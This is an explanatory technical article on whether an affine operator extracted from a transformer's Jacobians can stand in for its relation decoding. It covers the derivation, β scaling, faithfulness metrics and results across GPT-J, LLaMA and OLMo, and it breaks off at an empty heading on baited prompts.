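# Testing whether an extracted linear operator can replace a language model's own relation computation

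## What it means to replace a relation computation with a linear map

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Given "Miles Davis plays the", a good model puts most of the probability on "trumpet". Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks produce their outputs, want to know how the network gets from the name to the instrument. For many facts of this kind, one matrix and one constant vector can stand in for most of the network's layers. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) extracted such stand-ins from several models, chiefly GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. They reported that in 48% of the relations they tried, the stand-in recovered the right answer for a majority of subjects.

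A relational fact has a subject, a relation and an object. In "Miles Davis plays the trumpet", the subject is Miles Davis, the relation is "plays the instrument" and the object is trumpet. The same relation connects Carol Jantsch to the tuba.

### From "Miles Davis" to "trumpet"

GPT-J and the other models in this literature are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which produces one vector, called a hidden state, at each token position. In *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, Xia and Kalita (2025) describe GPT-J's new hidden state as the sum of the old state and the outputs of an attention step and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which is a small feed-forward network. Attention brings in information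 from other positions, while the MLP works on one position at a time. Both steps are non-linear, and a model stacks dozens of them.

Attention in these models runs only backwards. The state at "Davis" can therefore depend on "Miles", but not on "plays the", which comes later.

After the last layer, the model uses only the state at the final position to predict the next token. A component called the decoder head turns that state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the token with the highest score is the model's top prediction.

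Two of these hidden states matter for the substitution. The subject state, *s*, is the vector at the last token of the subject ("Davis"), taken after a chosen intermediate layer. By that point the early layers have added information about the subject, a process the literature calls enrichment. According to Hernandez and colleagues, the state for Miles Davis comes to contain the fact that he plays the trumpet along with unrelated facts, such as his birth in Alton, Illinois. The output state, *o*, is the final-layer vector at the last position of the prompt, from which the decoder head produces "trumpet". Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, summarise earlier mechanistic studies of the steps between the two states: MLP layers enrich the subject, then information about the relation moves to the final position, and finally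 attention heads (the separate units within an attention step) extract the attribute that the prompt asks for.

### What the operator replaces

Hernandez and colleagues write the whole passage from subject state to output state as a function:

*o* = *F*(*s*, *c*)

Here *c* is the context, meaning the prompt that names the relation, and *F* is whatever the network does with the two. If *c* stays fixed at "… plays the", *F* becomes a function of *s* alone, with a vector going in and a vector coming out. The proposed replacement for it is

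*o* ≈ *Ws* + *b*

where *W* is a matrix and *b* a constant vector, both specific to the relation. This pair is the operator. Researchers compute it from the model's own derivatives or fit it to examples. In GPT-J each hidden state has 4,096 entries, so *W* alone has more than 16 million, as Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, point out. They also give the clearest picture of the swap. A transformer is a chain of functions, one per layer, and the operator takes the place of every link from the chosen layer up to the decoder head. The early layers stay, so the operator does none of the enrichment. The decoder head stays too, and converts the operator's output into a token exactly as it would convert the model's own.

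The operator also does not determine which relation the prompt is about. The state for Miles Davis carries both the trumpet and Alton, his birthplace, and on reading "plays the" the full model has to select the instrument. An operator extracted from "plays the" prompts has that choice built in, and birthplaces require another operator extracted from other prompts. This makes the hypothesis narrower than it may sound. A function of two inputs can be linear in each while the other is fixed and still not be linear as a whole. For example, *xy* is linear in *x* when *y* is held at 3, but doubling both inputs quadruples the product. So the subject and the relation could interact in a highly non-linear way inside the model, and *F* could still look linear for every single prompt.

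Writing *F*(*s*, *c*) also assumes that all information specific to the subject enters through *s*, which is only roughly true. By the chosen layer, the positions of "plays" and "the" have already attended to "Davis" and may hold some information about him. Hernandez and colleagues call this leakage, and suspect it when edits to *s* lose their effect in deeper layers.

Another concern is that *s* may already contain the relation. In a prompt like "The capital of France is", the relation comes before the subject, and the researchers also put worked examples of the relation before each question. To check for this, they estimated operators on prompts with examples and applied them to subject states from prompts containing only the subject. The results were similar, which suggests that for most purposes *s* does not need to contain the relation beforehand.

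### Linear and affine

Most of these operators are affine, although the literature calls them linear. A linear map only multiplies its input by a matrix, so it sends zero to zero, and doubling the input doubles the output. An affine map also adds a constant after multiplying. For example, postage at 3 euros a kilo is linear in the weight, and adding a handling fee of 2 euros makes it affine.

The difference between a linear and an affine map matters because *b* is the same for every subject. If *W* contributed nothing, the operator would still output *b*, and the decoder head would turn *b* into some answer. Xia and Kalita measured the effect of *b* by leaving it out. On 14 morphological relations in GPT-J, such as forming a plural, the matrix alone reproduced the model's top token 90% of the time, against 95% for the full affine version. On the remaining relations, which concern meanings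 and encyclopedic facts, the figures were 40% without *b* and 61% with it. Morphological relations therefore seem close to strictly linear, while the others depend a fair amount on *b*.

### An older idea, learned from triples

The strictly linear version came first, and it was developed outside language models. In *Learning Distributed Representations by Mapping Concepts and Relations into a Linear Space* (2000), Paccanaro and Hinton described a method they named linear relational embedding, which represents each concept as a vector and each relation as a matrix. Multiplying a concept's vector by a relation's matrix, with no constant term added, should give a vector close to that of the related concept.

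Their simplest example is arithmetic modulo 10. If the digits 0 to 9 are spaced evenly around a circle, 36 degrees apart, "+3" is a rotation by 108 degrees, which takes 4, at 144 degrees, to 7, at 252 degrees. The method learned this layout from triples such as (4, +3, 7), using gradient ascent to adjust all the vectors and matrices together so that the correct answer became more probable than the alternatives. After training on 70 of the 90 possible triples, it completed all 90 correctly. On two small family trees with 112 facts, such as who is whose aunt, it also completed every triple when 12 were held out of training. On a larger, real family tree, most of its errors occurred because the learned "brother of" behaved like "son of the parents of", so it gave a man as his own brother.

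Hernandez and colleagues reused the name, and the abbreviation LRE, for a linear map between vectors that a language model has already learned. Paccanaro and Hinton could adjust the concept vectors until matrices connected them, so linearity was a design decision and the open question was whether it would generalise. A language model's vectors come from training on next-token prediction, which does not require any matrix to map musicians to instruments, so whether such a matrix exists has to be tested.

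### Three claims that come apart

Three different claims about a successful operator are easily confused. The first is that the object is *readable*, meaning that some linear or affine map recovers it from *s*. The second is *agreement*, meaning that the operator gives the same answers as the model. The third and strongest is a claim about *mechanism*, that the model itself computes its answer from *s* in a near-linear way.

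A post office example shows how these differ. Suppose every parcel has its weight printed on the label and the official price is 2 euros plus 3 per kilo. The correct price can then be computed from the label with an affine rule. One clerk ignores the labels and charges each customer whatever he remembers charging them last time, so the rule gives the correct prices but doesn't predict his. A second clerk uses a printed table: 5 euros up to one kilo, 8 up to two, and 11 up to three. If every parcel that morning weighs a whole number of kilos, the rule matches all her charges, even though she doesn't use it to set them. A parcel of one and a half kilos would reveal the difference, because she would charge 8 euros and the rule gives 6.50.

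Language models supply a real case of the forgetful clerk. Hernandez and colleagues baited GPT-J with prompts that stated a falsehood twice, for instance that the capital city of England is Oslo, and then began the sentence a third time. The model almost always repeated the falsehood; over 11,891 such prompts its top token was the true object in 2% of cases. The authors then applied the operator for the relation to the last mention of the subject, and the true object came out on top in 54%. London was often still readable while the model was answering Oslo. (This is also why the method interests people who want to catch a model in a false statement.)

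A linear readout can agree with a model even when the model is wrong, because it recovers the model's own answer rather than the correct one. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele et al., 2026) found that Llama-3.1 8B was poor at telling subjective statements from objective ones, and that a linear readout of its middle layers could still roughly reproduce its wrong answers.

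Whether a linear map can read out the object depends on the target, which can be the output state *o* or the vector that the decoder head stores for the object's token. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) reports that a linear map can recover these stored vectors from subject states. It attributes the opposite finding to Hernandez and colleagues, whose estimates rested on only a few examples per relation. Such a negative result may reflect the method used to look for the map, so it is weak evidence that no map exists.

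The founding paper moves from a claim about approximation to a claim about mechanism. Its abstract says that a linear transformation approximates the computation well for a subset of relations, while its introduction says that language models "implicitly implement" an affine relational embedding. After presenting the evidence on matching answers, the paper acknowledges that the encodings it found might be "correlative rather than causal", and tests this with experiments that edit *s*. Xia and Kalita ran no such experiments, and they list among their limitations that they assume the model uses these linear maps when it predicts a token.

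### The 47 relations

Hernandez and colleagues tested their operators on a hand-compiled dataset of 47 relations in four categories. Each relation has a list of subject–object pairs and a prompt template with a gap for the subject.

| Category | Relations | Subject–object pairs | Pairs GPT-J completes correctly | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 26 | 9,696 | 4,652 | country → capital city |
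| Commonsense | 8 | 374 | 219 | fruit → outside colour |
| Linguistic | 6 | 806 | 507 | adjective → antonym |
| Bias | 7 | 213 | 96 | occupation → gender |

The third column of numbers is included because the evaluation used only pairs that each model got right. This filter removes about half of the data for GPT-J. It also makes the model's answer and the dataset's answer the same, so the results can't distinguish readability from agreement. In the bias category, the listed object is a stereotype, such as "man" for "doctor", so a "right" completion shows only that the model reproduces the stereotype.

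The categories also differ in how many usable pairs each relation keeps, with an average of about 180 for factual relations and about 14 for bias relations. A single subject can therefore shift a bias relation's score by around seven percentage points, yet an average over all 47 relations gives each relation the same weight.

Later studies use different sets of relations. Christ and colleagues use all 47 relations in the collection and also built an extended set of 79 by adding relations that deliberately overlap in meaning. Rohweder and colleagues keep only the 28 whose subjects are named entities, such as people, countries and companies, because their method relies on the prompt "… is known for", which makes little sense after a verb or an adjective. Xia and Kalita instead use the Bigger Analogy Test Set, which has forty categories of fifty word pairs each. Valer and colleagues use four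 other datasets, in which the subject can be an entire sentence and the relation a question about its tense or truth.

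## How the operator is extracted from the model

Hernandez and colleagues obtained the matrix and constant by differentiating the model, rather than by fitting a map to pairs of subject and output states. They reasoned that if *F* is nearly linear, its slope at a few subjects should describe it for the others too.

### From one tangent to an average of eight

Take Miles Davis as the starting point, with subject state *s*₀ and the prompt fixed at "plays the". Running the model gives the output state *F*(*s*₀, *c*). Automatic differentiation, the same machinery that trains the network, then gives the derivative of every entry of the output state with respect to every entry of *s*₀. Together these derivatives form the Jacobian, which serves as the matrix *W*. For a subject state *s* not too far from *s*₀, the first-order Taylor expansion of *F* is

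*F*(*s*, *c*) ≈ *F*(*s*₀, *c*) + *W*(*s* − *s*₀)

In words: start from the output for Miles Davis, and add the change that the slope predicts for the step from him to the new subject. Multiplying out the bracket and collecting everything that doesn't involve *s* gives the operator:

*F*(*s*, *c*) ≈ *Ws* + *b*, where *b* = *F*(*s*₀, *c*) − *Ws*₀

At *s* = *s*₀ the two *W* terms cancel, so the operator reproduces the model's output for Miles Davis exactly. For Carol Jantsch, the operator's output is a prediction, because the derivation used neither her state nor the word "tuba".

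A single tangent carries the accidents of a single prompt, so Hernandez and colleagues averaged over *n* = 8 example subjects. For each one, they put the other seven in the prompt with their objects filled in, which makes the model likelier to continue with an instrument than with some other plausible word. The context therefore differs a little from example to example. If *J*ᵢ is the Jacobian at example *i*, the averaged operator has

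*W* = mean of *J*ᵢ

*b* = mean of [*F*(*s*ᵢ, *c*ᵢ) − *J*ᵢ*s*ᵢ]

Computing one full Jacobian takes as many passes through the model as the hidden state has entries. Rohweder and colleagues don't build the matrix, because scoring an operator requires only the product of *W* with each test subject's state. They get that product in a small, constant number of passes by differentiating twice.

The averaging rests on an assumption, which Hernandez and colleagues state in an appendix. They write the model's function as a linear part plus an error,

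*F*(*s*, *c*) = *b* + *Ws* + ε(*s*)

and assume that both the error ε and its derivative ε′ average to zero over the relation's subjects. *F* may wobble around the line, in other words, provided that it is too steep at some subjects and too shallow at others, in equal measure. This is a lot to ask of ε′. If all the subjects sit where *F* is flatter than the line connecting them, every example errs in the same direction, and adding more examples doesn't help.

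### Why the slope comes out too small

This error can occur even with a function of one variable, such as *f*(*x*) = tanh(*x*), an S-shaped curve that rises steeply through zero and levels off towards 1 on the right and −1 on the left. Suppose the two examples are *x* = 1 and *x* = −1. The function equals 0.76 and −0.76 at these points, so the line through them has a slope of 0.76. But the derivative, 1 − tanh²(*x*), is 0.42 at both points, so its mean is also 0.42. The two tangents cross the vertical axis at 0.34 and −0.34, which average to zero. The resulting operator is 0.42*x*, which gives 0.42 at *x* = 1 instead of the correct value of 0.76.

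The error ε relative to the line through the two points is zero at both examples, as the assumption requires. But its derivative is −0.34 at both, which violates the assumption.

Multiplying the slope by 0.76/0.42, or 1.81, corrects the fit at the two examples, but a linear operator still can't match tanh everywhere. At *x* = 3, tanh has flattened out just below 1, while the steeper operator gives 2.28.

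Hernandez and colleagues found the same kind of shortfall in GPT-J. They took pairs of subject states from one relation and divided the actual change in the output by the change that *W* predicts in that direction. The average ratio was about 2.5 for athletes and their sports, 3.1 for objects and their categories, 4.2 for countries and capitals, and 4.3 for names and likely birthplaces. They also point to layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size. The model applies it to *s* on the way in and to *o* on the way to the decoder head, so a longer input vector doesn't produce a correspondingly longer output, and *W* can get the direction of a change right but its size wrong.

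Their remedy is a constant, β, that makes the slope steeper:

LRE(*s*) = β*Ws* + *b*

For GPT-J they set β to 2.25, which is lower than any of the four ratios. They chose it by trying values from 0 to 5 and keeping the one at which faithfulness correlated best, across relations, with the causality score from their editing experiments. Mean faithfulness was 0.43 at β = 1 and 0.59 at β = 2.25. The argument about slopes explains why β should be greater than 1, but the specific value came from tuning. A single β also stretches every direction equally, which can't be right for all of them if *F* flattens out in some directions and stays linear in others.

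### Subject term and anchor

With β in the formula, the operator's output is the sum of a subject term, β*Ws*, and an anchor that is the same for every subject. Rohweder and colleagues point out that the decoder head normalises its input, so scaling the entire output would not change the ranking of tokens. β has an effect only because it changes the size of the subject term relative to the anchor.

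The anchor is also where two versions of the LRE part ways. The 2023 paper leaves the constant as it was before β came in:

*b* = mean of [*F*(*s*ᵢ, *c*ᵢ) − *J*ᵢ*s*ᵢ]

Rohweder and colleagues, writing in October 2026, apply β inside the constant as well:

*b*_β = mean of [*F*(*s*ᵢ, *c*ᵢ) − β*J*ᵢ*s*ᵢ]

With the rescaled constant, the operator can be rearranged into a form that is easy to interpret:

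β*Ws* + *b*_β = mean of *F*(*s*ᵢ, *c*ᵢ) + β × mean of *J*ᵢ(*s* − *s*ᵢ)

The operator starts with the average output for the example subjects and adds the predicted change in output from the examples to the new subject, enlarged by a factor of β.

The two constants differ by (β − 1) times the mean of *J*ᵢ*s*ᵢ, so they are identical at β = 1. At other values of β, they match only if that mean happens to be zero, as it does in the tanh example because the two points lie symmetrically around zero. Shifting the curve and its points three units to the right gives tanh(*x* − 3), with examples at 2 and 4. The slopes stay the same, and with β = 1.81 the rescaled version still returns the correct values of −0.76 and 0.76. The 2023 version returns 0.26 and 1.79 because its constant is too high by 1.02.

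In a language model, the corresponding error adds the same vector to the output for every subject, which can change which token ranks first. A β that works well for one version therefore may not work well for the other. In the 2023 version, a larger β improves the slope but also increases the shift. This may be part of the reason the tuned value of 2.25 is below the measured ratios, but that is only a conjecture.

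The anchor is a large part of the output in either case. Rohweder and colleagues report that without enlargement the average output dominates, and the operator returns much the same object for every subject. Even at β = 3, they found that the subject term in OLMo-3-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, was about 0.8 times as long as the anchor for two relations about countries and 0.4 to 0.6 times as long for two about athletes.

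### One β per model, or one per relation

Later papers disagree with the 2023 paper, and with each other, about how β is set. Rohweder and colleagues write that β was originally fitted for each relation, along with the layer. They adopt this as the established protocol, choosing from six layers and six values of β. But according to the main text of the 2023 paper, β is fixed once per language model, and according to an appendix, one constant for the whole model is enough for good performance across a range of relations. Only the layer and a setting for inverting the operator vary by relation.

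Valer and colleagues also chose β separately for each model and relation. Their best values ranged from 0.5 to 5.0. In four of the eight cases the best value was 5.0, the largest they tried, so a larger one might have worked better. Christ and colleagues describe their Jacobian baseline without any β. Its mean score on GPT-J was 0.41, close to the 0.43 that Hernandez and colleagues report for β = 1. The match could be accidental, because Christ and colleagues count agreement with the dataset's object.

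Two scores labeled "LRE" can therefore come from different operators, even for the same model and relation. Choosing one β for a whole model leaves little room to inflate the scores, but choosing a separate β for each of 28 relations leaves much more, especially if the researcher chooses each β using the same subjects that are scored.

### Fitting an operator to examples

Other researchers train the map, which the 2023 paper avoided. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used ridge regression in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* to test whether models invent answers more readily for relations that an affine map fits well. Christ and colleagues and Valer and colleagues each train the map on a different objective.

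| Method | Used by | What the procedure does | What it aims to match | Examples per relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged Jacobian | Hernandez and colleagues | Averages derivatives, no training | No target | 8 |
| Ridge regression | Lu and colleagues | Minimises squared distance plus a penalty on large entries of *W* | Hidden states of the correct answer | Three quarters of the available pairs |
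| Cross-entropy training | Christ and colleagues | Minimises surprise at the correct token | First token of the correct object | All pairs, or three quarters when testing on new subjects |
| KL probe | Valer and colleagues | Minimises divergence between two probability distributions | The model's own probabilities for a few answers | About 6,500 to 8,000 sentences |

Ridge regression's penalty is there because the training pairs are too few to determine the map. Each entry of the map's output has more coefficients than any relation had training pairs, so infinitely many maps would fit those pairs perfectly. Lu and colleagues found that ridge had 62% to 84% less squared error on held-out pairs than the smallest of these perfect fits, depending on the model.

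Lu and colleagues also use a different target from the output state. They write the question and the correct answer into one text, then average the hidden states over the subject's tokens at a middle layer and over the answer's tokens at a layer near the end. The answer average is the target, so it describes a word the model has already read, whereas the output state comes just before the answer and the model uses it to predict that word. To compare their measure with faithfulness, they fit a second set of maps to the model's state right before the answer, using examples where the model got the first token right.

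Christ and colleagues train a matrix by gradient descent while the language model stays frozen. They multiply the subject state by the matrix, pass the result to the decoder head, and adjust the matrix to raise the probability of the correct object's first token. Since the objective involves only token probabilities, the vector that the matrix produces may be far from any output state that the model itself would produce. They train some matrices one relation at a time and generate others from a compact set of parameters that all the relations share. In the shared version, the matrix for one relation depends partly on the data for the others.

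The KL probe of Valer and colleagues replaces the large matrix with one weight vector and one constant for each permitted answer. For the tense of a sentence, the answers are past, present and future. The probe computes a score for each, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. Training brings these probabilities close to the model's own, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. In Llama-3.1 8B, the probe for tense has 12,291 parameters, against more than 16 million for a full operator. It is also much faster, taking about 40 minutes for all layers together, compared with about 30 minutes per relation for one layer with their Jacobian operator. But the probe chooses only among the listed answers, while an operator followed by the decoder head has to find its answer in the entire vocabulary.

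### Reading the operator off the model or training it

As a baseline, Hernandez and colleagues fitted a linear regression to eight pairs. For every type of relation, it matched the model less often than the averaged Jacobian did. This is expected, because eight pairs show how the output varies along at most seven independent directions in a 4,096-dimensional space and give no information about the others. Eight Jacobians contain the model's local response in all 4,096 dimensions. The comparison shows that derivatives use scarce examples well, but not that regression would still do worse with hundreds of pairs.

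A trained map can also use information that the model doesn't use, which matters more for interpretation. Suppose that the guitarists in the training pairs all happen to be American and the pianists all Polish. A regression could predict the right instruments from the nationality encoded in the subject state, whether or not the model uses nationality to complete "plays the". If it doesn't, changing the state along the nationality direction leaves the output unchanged, so the derivative in that direction is zero and the Jacobian operator can't use it. Hernandez and colleagues draw a similar distinction between their method and probing, which trains a small classifier on hidden states. A probe may learn to solve the task by itself, and researchers use control tasks to detect this.

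The extraction method affects which claim a good score can support. If a matrix trained on correct objects works for new subjects, that shows the object can be read from *s*. A probe trained on the model's own probabilities tests agreement with the model's outputs. The Jacobian operator gives more direct evidence of how the model computes the relation, because it consists of the model's actual responses to changes in *s*. This evidence isn't conclusive, since those responses are local and a tuned β compensates for what they miss.

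Bad scores, unlike good ones, are more informative when they come from a trained map. Eight tangents may be too crude to reveal an affine map that exists, so a failure after training on thousands of examples gives better reason to doubt that a good one exists. Valer and colleagues report that their probe finds linear structure where their version of the LRE finds none, although the two methods needed different prompts.

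### Layer, examples and prompt

Apart from β, the researcher has to choose a layer, a set of examples and a prompt. If the layer is too early, the model has not finished enriching the subject's representation. In GPT-J, the operator for athletes and their sports worked when Hernandez and colleagues read the subject state at any layer from 7 to 17, but its faithfulness fell sharply at later layers. They suspect that the state in those layers mainly encodes the model's prediction of the next word and no longer describes the subject. When they removed the words "plays the sport of", so that the sport was the next word after the name, faithfulness kept improving in the later layers.

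Hernandez and colleagues used causality scores to choose a layer for each relation. Rohweder and colleagues searched for the best layer in OLMo-3-7B and found that it was layer 17 for 15 of the 28 relations and one of five other layers for the rest. Lu and colleagues instead chose one middle layer in each model and used it for every relation.

In their 2023 paper, Hernandez and colleagues used eight examples because that was the most they could fit on a single graphics card with GPT-J. For most relations, the scores began to level off after five examples, the number that Valer and colleagues later used. Hernandez and colleagues computed the derivatives for the same eight subjects that appeared in one another's prompts, while Rohweder and colleagues used one set of eight for the derivatives and another for the prompt.

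The wording of the prompt made little difference in the cases Hernandez and colleagues checked. Faithfulness was between 0.84 and 0.87 for four ways of asking for a capital city, and between 0.41 and 0.46 for three ways of asking for an occupation. A change of format can matter more. When Valer and colleagues adapted the LRE to questions about whole sentences, it needed a different template from the one they used for their probe. With this template, Gemma-2 (two billion parameters) was strongly biased towards "Arabic" and "Swahili" when asked which language a sentence was in, and they suspect the template was the cause. The prompt is part of *F*, so a new template can change the function that the LRE is meant to approximate.

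## Faithfulness as agreement with the model's own answer

An operator extracted from eight subjects is useful only if it also works for other subjects. To find out how often it does, Hernandez and colleagues run the model on a new subject in the ordinary way and note which token comes out on top. They then take the same subject state, apply the operator, pass the result through the same decoder head and note the top token again. Faithfulness is the share of subjects for which the two tokens match. With *D*(*v*)ₜ for the score that the decoder head gives token *t* when its input is the vector *v*, the definition is:

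model's answer = argmaxₜ *D*(*F*(*s*, *c*))ₜ

operator's answer = argmaxₜ *D*(β*Ws* + *b*)ₜ

faithfulness = (test subjects with identical answers) / (all test subjects)

"Argmax" picks the token with the highest score from GPT-J's entire vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so the operator's answer isn't restricted to a list of instruments.

This definition compares the operator's answer with the model's answer, not with the dataset's correct one. Carol Jantsch plays the tuba, but if the model answered "trombone", a faithful operator would also have to answer "trombone".

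### The 2023 protocol

The dataset filter keeps only facts the model completes correctly. For example, the relation between countries and capitals has 24 pairs. Eight are used in the prompt and to compute the derivatives, which leaves 16 for testing. GPT-J completes all 16 correctly, so the filter keeps them all. It removes most of the pairs of companies and their chief executives.

The filter excludes wrong completions because they may be guesses, or filler words such as "the", and agreement on them would be weak evidence that the operator decodes the relation. The drawback is that the score covers only facts the model completes correctly.

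An operator depends on the eight examples used to build it, so the researchers repeated the procedure 24 times per relation with different random draws and reported the mean and standard deviation. The score was 0.88 ± 0.07 for capitals and much less stable for presidents and their election years, at 0.52 ± 0.20. The standard deviations show how much the choice of examples matters. They are less informative about how the operator would do on countries or presidents outside the dataset, because every draw reuses the same short list.

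The operator's answer counts as faithful if its first token matches the model's, because the output state is the vector from which the model produces only one token. For "Foo Fighters", the operator only has to produce the same first token as the model. This is harmless in 26 of the 47 relations, where every object in the dataset starts with a different token. In the other relations, some objects share a first token, so some wrong answers can count as correct.

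### Scores on GPT-J

Hernandez and colleagues report faithfulness above 60% for almost half of the relations. In their table, 22 of the 46 relations (48%) score above 0.60, which is presumably the source of the paper's headline figure. However, the introduction describes that figure as the share of relations in which the operator works for "a majority of the subjects". If a majority means more than half, the count is 31 relations, or 67%. The paper's running example, from musicians to instruments, scores 0.59, which is between the two thresholds.

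Faithfulness varies widely across relations. It is highest for adjectives and their comparatives (0.98), occupations and their stereotypical gender (0.98), and verbs and their past tense (0.95). Capitals score 0.88. It is lowest for Pokémon and their evolutions (0.15), people and their mothers (0.14) or fathers (0.07), and companies and their chief executives (0.06).

The published scores average about 0.83 for bias relations, 0.78 for linguistic ones, 0.64 for commonsense and 0.48 for factual. The method is therefore weakest on the encyclopedic facts that motivate it. Factual relations also have the most subjects, so the overall mean falls from 0.59 to roughly 0.49 when each relation is weighted by its number of test subjects instead of counted once.

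GPT-J names the right chief executive for 69 companies according to the main text, and a table in the appendix gives an average of 90, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the low score for this relation. None of the linear maps the researchers tried matched the model's answer more than 6% of the time. They take this as a sign of non-linear decoding, but a low score alone isn't enough to support that conclusion.

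### Four simpler maps

Hernandez and colleagues tested whether a simpler map could do as well as the operator, which scored 0.59. They tried four alternatives, each of which leaves something out, and the operator matched the model most often in every category of relation.

The simplest alternative is the identity map, which passes the subject state unchanged to the decoder head. Its low scores show that the object is not already the most prominent word in a subject state such as the one for "Miles Davis", so the operator must change the state before the decoder head can predict the object.

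A translation adds one constant vector to every subject state. This vector is the average difference between output state and subject state over the eight examples. The method resembles word-vector arithmetic, where adding a fixed "capital of" direction to "France" should give "Paris". Because a translation has no matrix, everything in the subject state passes through unchanged, including Miles Davis's birthplace. The translation did worse than the operator, which is evidence that the matrix helps by selecting and rotating the relevant part of the subject state.

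The paper concludes from these two comparisons that both the matrix and the constant are necessary. This follows for the matrix but not quite for the constant, since neither alternative keeps the matrix and drops the constant. Xia and Kalita later ran that test and found that the constant mattered little for morphological relations.

The third alternative applies the averaged-Jacobian method to the subject's raw embedding, the vector that the model looks up before any layer has run. This tests whether the operator relies on the identity of the word, as a map from "Germany" to "German" might. Faithfulness was low, so for most relations the operator needs the information that the early layers add. The table of settings shows two exceptions: the relation between first names and gender, and the one between presidents and election years. For both, the best layer found was the raw embedding, so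 the operator cannot depend on information from the early layers.

The fourth alternative is linear regression on the same eight examples. Lu and colleagues gave regression far more data and scored it in nearly the same way as the 2023 paper, on held-out facts for which the model's first token is correct. In four models with seven or eight billion parameters, their ridge maps reached a mean faithfulness of 0.53 to 0.56 over 28 relations. Always giving the most common answer would have scored about 0.20. The models and relations differ from those of 2023, so these scores can't be used to rank the two methods. Still, regression seems to have lost in 2023 more because it had too few examples than because fitted maps are weak.

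### GPT-2-XL, LLaMA-13B and OLMo-3-7B

Hernandez and colleagues repeated the measurement on GPT-2-XL, which is older and smaller than GPT-J, and on LLaMA-13B, which is larger. Relations that scored well in GPT-J tended to score well in both. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order, was 0.85 between GPT-J and GPT-2-XL, 0.71 between GPT-J and LLaMA-13B, and 0.58 between GPT-2-XL and LLaMA-13B.

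The filter leaves each model with a different set of test facts. On average, GPT-2-XL correctly names 15 of the chief executives, GPT-J 90 and LLaMA-13B about 156. A larger model is therefore scored on more obscure facts. If those are harder for a linear map to reproduce, the larger model could have lower faithfulness even if it computes the relation in the same way.

Rohweder and colleagues measured faithfulness again in 2026, on OLMo-3-7B and the 28 relations with named entities as subjects. The extremes stayed where they were, while much of the middle moved:

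| Relation | Facts GPT-J got right (average) | Faithfulness, GPT-J | Faithfulness, OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country → largest city | 16 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Country → capital | 16 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Name → gender | 11 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Athlete → sport | 244 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Musician → instrument | 238 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Country → currency | 19 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Landmark → country | 565 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
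| Company → headquarters | 316 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| Person → father | 206 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Company → chief executive | 90 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

In OLMo-3-7B, 17 of the 28 relations exceed 0.60, against 10 of the same 28 in GPT-J, and the mean is 0.66 against 0.52. The two procedures differ too much for this gap to show that newer models are more linear. Rohweder and colleagues tuned the layer and β for each relation on the same subjects they then scored, and they describe the results as in-sample. They also scored every subject in a relation, including the 16 they had used as examples, so only eight of the 24 countries were new to the operator. The overlap hardly matters for relations with hundreds of subjects, so the large gains for landmarks and instruments probably have another cause.

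Another experiment in the same paper shows how much a score can depend on the choice of subjects. It used 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and for which OLMo-3-7B names both cities correctly. With the layer and β fixed, the operator recovered 12 of the 22 capitals, or 55%. It recovered seven of the nine from the original dataset but only five of the 13 for newly added countries, which appear less often in text. Its mistakes on capitals and largest cities included Paris for Morocco and Geneva for Switzerland. The 0.88 score for capitals therefore applies to a short list of mostly familiar countries, and would probably be lower across all the countries whose capitals the model knows.

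### When agreement and correctness come apart

Christ and colleagues also report "faithfulness", but they define it as accuracy against the object listed in the dataset. That quantity is better called gold accuracy ("gold" being the usual term for the answers in a dataset). The two measures treat the model's mistakes differently:

| Model | Operator | Counts towards faithfulness | Counts towards gold accuracy |
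|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Same right answer | Yes | Yes |
| Right | Wrong | No | No |
| Wrong | Same wrong answer | Yes | No |
| Wrong | Right | No | Yes |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | No | No |

Only the third and fourth rows differ, so for any set of subjects

faithfulness − gold accuracy = share of errors copied − share of errors corrected

The 2023 filter leaves no model errors for the operator to copy or correct, so those scores can be described as either agreement with the model or accuracy. The Decoder's *Researchers discover a surprisingly simple retrieval mechanism in LLMs* reported that the functions retrieved "the correct information" about 60 percent of the time. That is true of the filtered facts, but a reader who doesn't know about the filter would take it for the operator's accuracy on facts in general, which the experiment did not measure.

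Suppose a model correctly names the instrument of 60 out of 100 musicians, and the operator gives the same answer for 50 of those. Of the model's 40 mistakes, the operator copies 20 and corrects 4. Over all 100 musicians, its faithfulness is 70% and its gold accuracy is 54%. A second operator that copies 4 mistakes and corrects 20 has a faithfulness of 54% and a gold accuracy of 70%. The 2023 protocol counts only the 60 musicians the model gets right, so it gives both operators 50 out of 60, or 83%, and doesn't distinguish an operator that imitates the model from one that improves on it.

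Lu and colleagues keep the filter. Rohweder and colleagues compare the operator's output with the model's own top token, whether or not it is right, so a copied mistake counts as a success. Christ and colleagues mention no filter, and under their definition even a perfect copy of GPT-J would lose points for each of GPT-J's errors. Their mean of 0.41 for the Jacobian operator should therefore not be read as a failed replication of the 0.59 reported in 2023.

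Each convention suits a different purpose. Christ and colleagues train their own operators on the dataset's objects, so it makes sense to measure how many of those objects the operators recover. But an operator meant to replace part of the model fails whenever it corrects the model's answer, even though the correction might be useful.

Gold accuracy also depends on how the dataset is written. The dataset lists one colour for each fruit, even where several are reasonable. In the test with 22 countries, Rohweder and colleagues scored the operator against the listed city. They found that the model writes São Paulo without the accent, as "Sao", which counted as a miss because it begins with a different token from the listed name. "Delhi" also counted as a miss because the listed capital was "New Delhi". Faithfulness only requires the operator to choose the same spelling as the model.

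### Baited prompts

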